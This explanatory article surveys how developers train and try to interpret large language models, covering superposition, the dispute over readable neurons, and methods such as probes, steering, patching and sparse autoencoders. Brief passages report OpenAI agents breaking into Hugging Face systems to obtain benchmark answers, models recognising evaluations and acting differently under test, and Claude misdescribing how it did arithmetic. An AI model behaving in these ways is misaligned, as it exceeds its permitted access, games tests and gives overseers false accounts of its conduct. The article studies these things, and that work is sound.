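# What developers understand about large AI models, and the risk of relying on AI to correct AI

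## What developers know about their models and what they do not

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which text is likely to follow. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies can describe in detail how they train a model, but they cannot fully explain how the finished model arrives at what it writes. Researchers call this opacity, meaning that people can inspect a system's internals and still cannot explain its behaviour from them. Companies increasingly use AI tools to find and repair faults, including some in AI systems, and whether anyone can check those repairs depends partly on how well people understand the systems involved.

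### How people make a model

Engineers design the architecture, which fixes how many numbers the model contains and the order in which it combines them. Nearly all current language models use a variant of one design, the transformer. Engineers also write the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, and build the data pipeline that collects and filters the text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such choices to the water, sunlight and trellis that a gardener gives a plant, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

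Nobody writes the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine what it computes. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. So they start with random values and give the model snippets of text with a single task, to predict the next word. Suppose the real text continues with "Austin" and the model gave that word a probability $p$. The usual measure of error, the loss, is $L = -\log p$: about 2.3 if the model gave "Austin" a 10% chance, about 0.7 if it gave 50%. Calculus then yields, for each weight $w$, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

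$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size that the engineers choose. Training repeats this trillions of times. At no point does a person decide what any particular weight should be.

The result, a base model, continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's outline of this stage. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

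### From a prompt to the next word

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step lets every position draw on the positions before it: at the final word, "is", the model computes how much to take from "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the list it already has. Then a bank of neurons works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function $f$ that typically turns negative totals into zero or something close to it:

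$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is any value the model computes while processing an input. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed. The layer adds its neurons' contributions to the running list and passes the list upward.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Ordinary code then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes limiting the draw to the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. The system appends the chosen token, ideally "Austin", and runs the whole calculation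 again for the next one.

Each operation in this chain is elementary arithmetic, and a developer can record every one. But no line of the code mentions Texas.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone understands these models often mean different things by "understand". It can mean having access to the weights, knowing how the model was trained, predicting its behaviour, explaining what caused a particular output, or ruling out a hidden behaviour. Developers' understanding ranges from complete to almost none across these five senses, roughly in the order listed.

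Developers have complete access to their models. They can read every weight, record every activation, and change either to see how the output changes. That is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. A customer who uses the model over the internet sees only the text going in and coming out, so to that customer the model is a black box. James Henry, an amateur researcher, calls this a limit of access and not of the technology in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026). Henry was responding to a university lecture with a quiz slide that said AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. The slide was right that no one fully understands them, but wrong to imply that no one can look inside. Similarly, biologists have had the wiring diagram of a 302-neuron worm since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. Specialists disagree about how much of a model's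 interior people can already read. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire holds that most neurons are readable, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

Developers also know the training recipe, since they wrote it, but that doesn't mean they understand the model it produces. It is fair to assume that the designer of a bridge or a payroll system understands it, because the designer gave each part a purpose. A training recipe specifies how training adjusts the weights rather than what parts the model will have, so an engineer who knows the recipe can predict only loosely what structure will form.

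Developers can predict a good deal about how their models will behave, though only indirectly. Nobody can work out from a model's weights and activations how it will respond to a new prompt, so companies test the model on many tasks and extrapolate, which is called behavioural evaluation. This works fairly well for average performance on familiar kinds of task and much less well for unusual cases. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan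 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Researchers have causally explained individual outputs only for selected examples. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal activity representing Texas appeared before the model produced "Austin". When researchers replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step helped produce the answer. The paper also reports that, even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it showed might have been an artefact of the tools. A person needed a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of only tens of words, while a working assistant deals with thousands of words at a time.

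Ruling out a hidden behaviour is the hardest of the five, because it requires a claim about every input the model might ever receive. No developer can do this, but a developer can estimate how probable such a behaviour is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does so for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed to be "very unlikely" in its models, and based this on four weaker judgments. It considered such misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experience with deliberately adversarial training, "somewhat unlikely" given the training processes of the models in question, and "unlikely" given the results of the alignment assessment. The four judgments support a stronger one only to the extent that they would not all fail together, and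 Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), cites figures from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of the direction in which this recognition changed the choice, or by how much. If it mostly made the model behave better, the audit makes the model look better than it is, and readers cannot correct for this.

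### What developers say

The heads of these companies acknowledge the gap. On 30 May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The wording comes from a machine-generated transcript, dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). The interviewer asked whether that was an argument against releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, that people can still follow rules and explain their thinking, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

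The reply is partly right, since predicting a model's behavior does not always require knowing its mechanism. Its claim about explanation is weaker. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the last digit. A model asked for its reasons can therefore give a plausible account of a calculation it did not perform. Events since 2024, above all the Hugging Face break-in, also count against the description "extremely well characterized".

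Anthropic's statements are blunter. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, opens the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the page that collects its papers, by saying of models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In March 2025 the company said, a little more carefully, that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. A month later Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In a footnote he softened that claim, listing economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

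Amodei had reasons to stress the problem. In his essay, he asks for more investment in interpretability and for export controls on chips, and he mentions that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from explainable models. Altman was defending his company's releases and had reason to play the problem down, but he conceded the central point. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that none of the AI companies disputed that point.

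Amodei set a goal for Anthropic: by 2027, interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". Seventeen months later, developers sounded less optimistic. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in September that every leading laboratory now has a team whose task is to find out what its own AI is doing. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, as writing that auditing models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same week that monitoring the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder. His remark concerns the reasoning that recent models often write out before they answer, which developers read for signs of trouble, rather than the models'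 weights. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, wrote out less of its reasoning than its predecessors. In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

### Faults with a line of code and faults without one

In Amodei's example, a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed it to. When such a feature breaks, an engineer can in principle trace the problem to the faulty instruction.

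This holds even for the software that surrounds a language model. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another was a faulty configuration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and could exclude the most likely next word from consideration. It was hard to track down because its symptoms changed with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were running, and because an earlier workaround had hidden it. Still, engineers isolated the faulty operation in a short test program and replaced it. In 2026, a fault in Claude Code, the company's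 programming tool, got past human and automated reviewers, and Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause. In each of these cases, engineers traced the problem to a piece of code or a setting that someone could correct.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault in ChatGPT. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, though nobody had asked for it. Some months later, analysts noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs from training. They found that the reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit then appeared in responses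 where the personality was switched off. OpenAI says later training spread it, partly because the company reused model-written answers as training examples.

OpenAI traced the habit to the reward signal and the training data, rather than to the model itself, where a programmer would look. The reward and data explain what pushed the weights toward the habit, but they do not identify which weights carry it. OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which could help only models it had yet to train. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it often mentioned goblins. For that model, OpenAI added a sentence to the standing instructions in Codex telling the model to leave goblins out.

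## Why the internals of large models resist explanation

OpenAI had to tell GPT-5.5 to leave out goblins because nobody could identify and change the weights responsible. Researchers have offered several reasons for this difficulty: the models are large, their mechanisms come from training rather than a designer, their features overlap, there are too few human words for what they represent, and only a small share of money and staff goes into studying them. These reasons are not equally good. The overlap explanation, on which much of the field had built its methods, drew serious criticism in late 2026.

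### Size

Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba that anyone can download, is small by current standards. It has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 37,000 hours, roughly eighteen years of full-time work. For the library, software tested them faster by pushing each neuron's activation up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. Another AI model labelled the 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI.

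Cataloguing the parts is therefore feasible, at least for a model of this size, but working out how they interact is harder. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion possible pairs of neurons, and what a pair does may depend on a third neuron and on the prompt. Most pairs don't matter for any given answer, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining large models to billions of parameters that an algorithm tunes automatically. The automatic tuning matters more than the number of parameters, which mainly adds to the work. Engineers can find their way around some conventional programs with tens of millions of lines because other engineers divided them into named parts. Biologists, by contrast, still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons.

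### Mechanisms that nobody designed

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann apply this to language models. People understand the hardware and the code very well, and they tend to think they know the problem because they wrote the training objective, but they don't know the procedure. Gradient descent keeps whatever arrangement of weights lowers the loss, whether or not a person could follow it. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths that nobody at Anthropic chose.

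A neural network also lacks the parts list that comes with a designed machine, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. They often speak of circuits, sets of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable step of computation, but they have no agreed rule for where one circuit stops and the next begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this problem is the source of the confusion, although it looks like an implementation detail.

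The lack of a designer is probably the most fundamental of the proposed causes, because it contributes to the others. A designer would have named the parts and documented any that served more than one function. But a system can be explained even if nobody designed it. Physiologists can explain how the heart pumps because it has chambers and valves that a person can tell apart and study separately. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has comparable parts.

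### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Early interpretability researchers had hoped that each neuron would respond to only one. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard explanation at the time, that cats and cars had no known underlying feature in common and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

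The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally. A dimension is one number in a list of activations.

Suppose a model has only two numbers to work with and needs to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

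$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To store the features at strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the model adds up $h = x_1w_1+x_2w_2+x_3w_3$. To read a feature back, it multiplies $h$ by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the results. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is $-0.5$, the reading for the first feature is

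$$r_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12\,(x_2+x_3),$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, removes them and leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.

If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. A later part of the model that reads only the first feature would get the same value if that feature were active alone at half strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

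Suppose someone inspects the two stored numbers one at a time, as researchers inspect neurons. The first number is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is. The first feature doesn't affect the second number, but one of the other features raises it and the other lowers it. Both numbers look polysemantic, even though the three features are distinct.

Whether overlap is worth the interference depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of the three features is active independently with probability $p$. The overlapping scheme fails when two or more are active, which has probability $3p^2-2p^3$. Without overlap, the model could give two features a number each and drop the third, which would fail whenever the third was active, with probability $p$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, overlap fails on about 0.03% of inputs and dropping a feature fails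 on 1%. If each is active half the time, the two schemes fail equally often, and above that rate overlap fails more often. Most properties of text are rare. Few sentences mention Dallas, and hardly any mention both Dallas and goblins, so training that lowers the average error is likely to favour overlap.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have far more room for features. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that $n$ neurons can hold roughly $e^{Cn}$ features if a little overlap is allowed, where $C$ depends on how much overlap is tolerable. Crowding can also make two concepts together look like a third, which is a worse error than a weakened reading. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows five concepts packed into two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

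*Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic, showed directly that small networks behave like this under fairly natural conditions, and suggested that networks used in practice might too. The evidence for large models was less direct, and polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere and the network has enough dimensions for both.

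If large models rely heavily on superposition, people learn little by studying their neurons one by one. Anthropic concluded this in October 2023, writing that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features that people may be able to name.

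### The dispute over neurons

Nick Cammarata helped find the examples that convinced the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread them, after he went back to Inception v1, the early image-recognition network where they were found. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that occurs in both. In another famous example, the network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could read it. Cammarata says that nothing reads that combination of neurons.

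Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining Inception v1. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He applied architectural changes that engineers had since devised to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot have made the layer unreadable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable throughout. The smaller ones had less specific neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This also weakens the case that size is a cause, at least in image networks.

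For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model in the neuron catalogue. Neurons in such models can give strongly negative as well as positive outputs, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

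The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is treated as a single thing. Counting by poles also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two clean poles. Controlled measurements, some of which predate the essay, provide better support for the case for neurons.

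Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested in January whether a few neurons could account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, "like", to "likes". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference and kept only the top few, fixing all the rest at their average values. If $m$ is the preference, the share that a set of neurons $C$ preserves is

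$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1, and fixing those same neurons while leaving the others alone nearly abolished the preference. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features to do the same.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured each layer's output after the model had already mixed its neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the mixing, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders. They also found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing these altered the model's answer about the state capital. Their results show that a few neurons can control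 a behaviour, but not that a person can say what each of those neurons does. The grammar task is also limited, since it offers the model only two forms of one verb.

Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire followed up the essay on 10 November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. However, random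 text is an easy comparison, and about a quarter of the effect was missing even among the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method later that month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama makes the model more likely to output "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to a jumble of unrelated inputs, but it has one consistent effect on the output.

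Overall, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This undermines the practical worry that a neuron's contribution at a given moment is an unreadable blend. But the result doesn't count neurons that mean one thing in a legal text and something unrelated in a recipe, which are still polysemantic in the ordinary sense.

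Other specialists were less impressed. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Potts had been enthusiastic about the field as a whole a year earlier, when he called its pace of innovation incredible and its success stories fast-growing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far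 and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts's word "hunch" is a fair description of the essay, but a less fair one of the related measurements, which come from three separate groups. Those measurements make it hard to argue that neurons are a hopeless starting point. They don't rule out superposition in language models, since a model could easily have many readable neurons and also store other features across combinations of neurons.

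### From a readable neuron to an explained answer

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function a person can name, while Hilton's figure refers to how the whole model works.

If every neuron in a model had an accurate label, a researcher could see that a neuron labelled "Texas" was active while the model processed the prompt about Dallas. To explain why the model then wrote "Austin", the researcher would also need to know what activated the neuron, which later neurons used its output, and whether the answer would have been different without it. Neuron labels also leave out the attention steps.

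Labelling a neuron can explain little about how a model reaches an answer. An automated description of what activates the "John" neuron does not mention John, while "adds John" describes its output well. Neither description explains how the model recognised that the question was about the Gospel. Facts are also spread across many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many of them before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so researchers can identify the fact, but an explanation of it has to cover many small contributions and how they add up.

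That explanation seems to get longer as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Size is therefore still an obstacle, even if every neuron is perfectly legible. A loss averaged over ordinary text also reveals little about rare behaviour, which is often what a developer most wants to rule out.

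A partial reading of a model's internals is enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a detector can be useful even to someone who doesn't know how the model will use what it detects.

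### Concepts without words

A neuron that detects V shapes is easy to name once someone has spotted the shape, but some of what a model represents may have no name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. They propose coining words, some for human concepts that people want to teach a model and some for a model's concepts that people need to learn. To demonstrate this, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

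Both of those words convey a human concept to the model. Making models less opaque requires conveying the model's concepts to people, which is harder because a person would have to learn a concept from examples without anyone being able to define it. This difficulty is a reason to extend our language rather than give up, as physicists did when they needed a word for entropy.

Marvin Pafla and colleagues at the University of Waterloo are more pessimistic. An explanation has to be simpler than the model, so researchers replace the model with something easier to understand, such as a list of features or a diagram of a circuit. This requires them to impose abstractions, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson et al., 2026) argues that people then mistake these abstractions for the model's own concepts. Pafla and colleagues call this an ontological obstacle because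 it concerns what the model's computation really contains.

A contrasting example is a scoring rule that a clinic uses to decide which patients with chest pain see a heart specialist the same day. The rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65, subtracts 1 if there is a clear non-cardiac cause, and fast-tracks anyone who reaches 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. A raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5, so the patient is fast-tracked, and everyone in the room can see what changed the decision and what would reverse it. In the same example, a physician asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin changed, and it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

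The clinic example sets a good standard for people who use a model at work, but a developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden tendency to cheat on tests needs a different one. The objection that researchers read their own concepts into the model is more serious, though they have a partial answer. In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, the labels "Texas" and "California" correctly predicted how the answer would change, which would be surprising if researchers had only projected those concepts onto the model.

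The answer is partial because a rival description might have predicted the same change. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to find responses to human emotion in a dead fish. They point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

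It is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from missing words, since nobody has a way to count concepts that people cannot name. If Cammarata's audit is roughly right, a small minority of the neurons in one open model cannot be described at all. That makes missing words a weaker explanation of today's opacity than the number of interactions, though they could matter more for models that go further beyond what people know.

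### Money, staff and access

A company can sell a model that nobody can explain, as long as it works, so the commercial reward goes to capability. In April 2025 Amodei, an advocate of interpretability, said that in his opinion it was getting less attention than the constant stream of new models, but he put no figure on the gap. Its size is uncertain because the large developers do not publish how they divide their staff and budgets between interpretability and capability. The neuron papers do suggest that a few people can advance the field. The paper by Arora and colleagues has four authors, Goodfire's has five and Anthropic's has two.

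Capability research also keeps changing the models that interpretability researchers study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty, because outsiders can examine the weights of Llama or Qwen but not those of the leading closed models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on architectures that are not public.

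Incentives explain why large models have stayed opaque better than they explain why the models are opaque in the first place. More funding would probably have produced the neuron results sooner, but it wouldn't have removed the problem, because a well-staffed field can still pursue the wrong idea. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent about three years building tools to untangle something much less tangled than they thought, and a bigger budget might just have paid for more of those tools.

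They may be starting to shift. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The talks also give Goodfire a financial stake in whether people accept the claim that neural networks are already clean.

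## How interpretability research explains what a model computes

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers study neurons or other units in two ways. They read activations to learn what information the model holds at a given stage of processing, and they change activations to learn how that information affects its behaviour. Reading activations takes little effort, but the results are easy to over-interpret. Changing them gives better evidence, though usually about one narrow behaviour at a time.

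### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. To find out whether a model registers the past tense, the researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through it, records the list of activations $h$ at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

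comes out near 1 for sentences in the past tense and near 0 for the rest. The model itself stays as it was. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A high score can still be misleading because a flexible enough probe can learn arbitrary patterns. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, the result is very little evidence that the model encodes the information. The more basic problem is that the model may never use the information a probe finds. Information left over from an earlier step can be just as readable as the facts that decide the answer, and a probe can't distinguish them.

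Steering goes some way towards testing for use. A researcher averages the activations over, say, polite replies, subtracts the average over rude ones, and adds the resulting direction $v$ to the activations while the model is writing:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. If the replies become more polite, the direction can change politeness. That doesn't prove the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes, and a large $\alpha$ can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use.

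Activation patching avoids some of this artificiality by using values from a real run. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and again on the same sentence with "Oakland". During a further run on the Dallas sentence, the researcher overwrites the activations of one component with those from the Oakland run. If $M$ is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", the effect of the component is

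$$s=M(\text{original run})-M(\text{patched run}).$$

Repeating this for every layer and word position gives a map of where the difference between the two sentences travels through the model.

The map covers only that difference. Both sentences call for a capital city, so any component that recognises this behaves the same in both runs and has a measured effect of zero, even though the model could not answer without it. Redundancy causes a similar error. If either of two components is enough to produce "Austin", patching one changes little, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

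Testing every connection separately is also slow. A common shortcut multiplies the difference in an activation between the two runs by the rate at which $M$ changes with that activation. This scores all the connections after two forward runs and one backward run, but it assumes that $M$ changes in proportion to the activation, which is often untrue. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit found by such methods typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

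### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to know what to look for before using a probe, but can use a sparse autoencoder to search for features without labels. This method assumes that the model stores features in superposition.

Take a list of activations $x$ with 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list $z$, perhaps 32,000 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

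$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad x'=W_d z+b_d.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_e$ looks for one candidate feature, and the corresponding entry of $b_e$ shifts how much evidence that feature needs before it counts as active. The ReLU sets negative results to zero, so an inactive feature contributes nothing. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction, and $b_d$ is a baseline that is always present. Training adjusts all four to minimise

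$$L=|x-x'|^2+\lambda|z|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the values in $z$, multiplied by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. If $\lambda$ were too large, the autoencoder would set every value in $z$ to zero. Engineers also fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every value in $z$ and double the columns, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or using fewer features. Once training ends, people or other AI models read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

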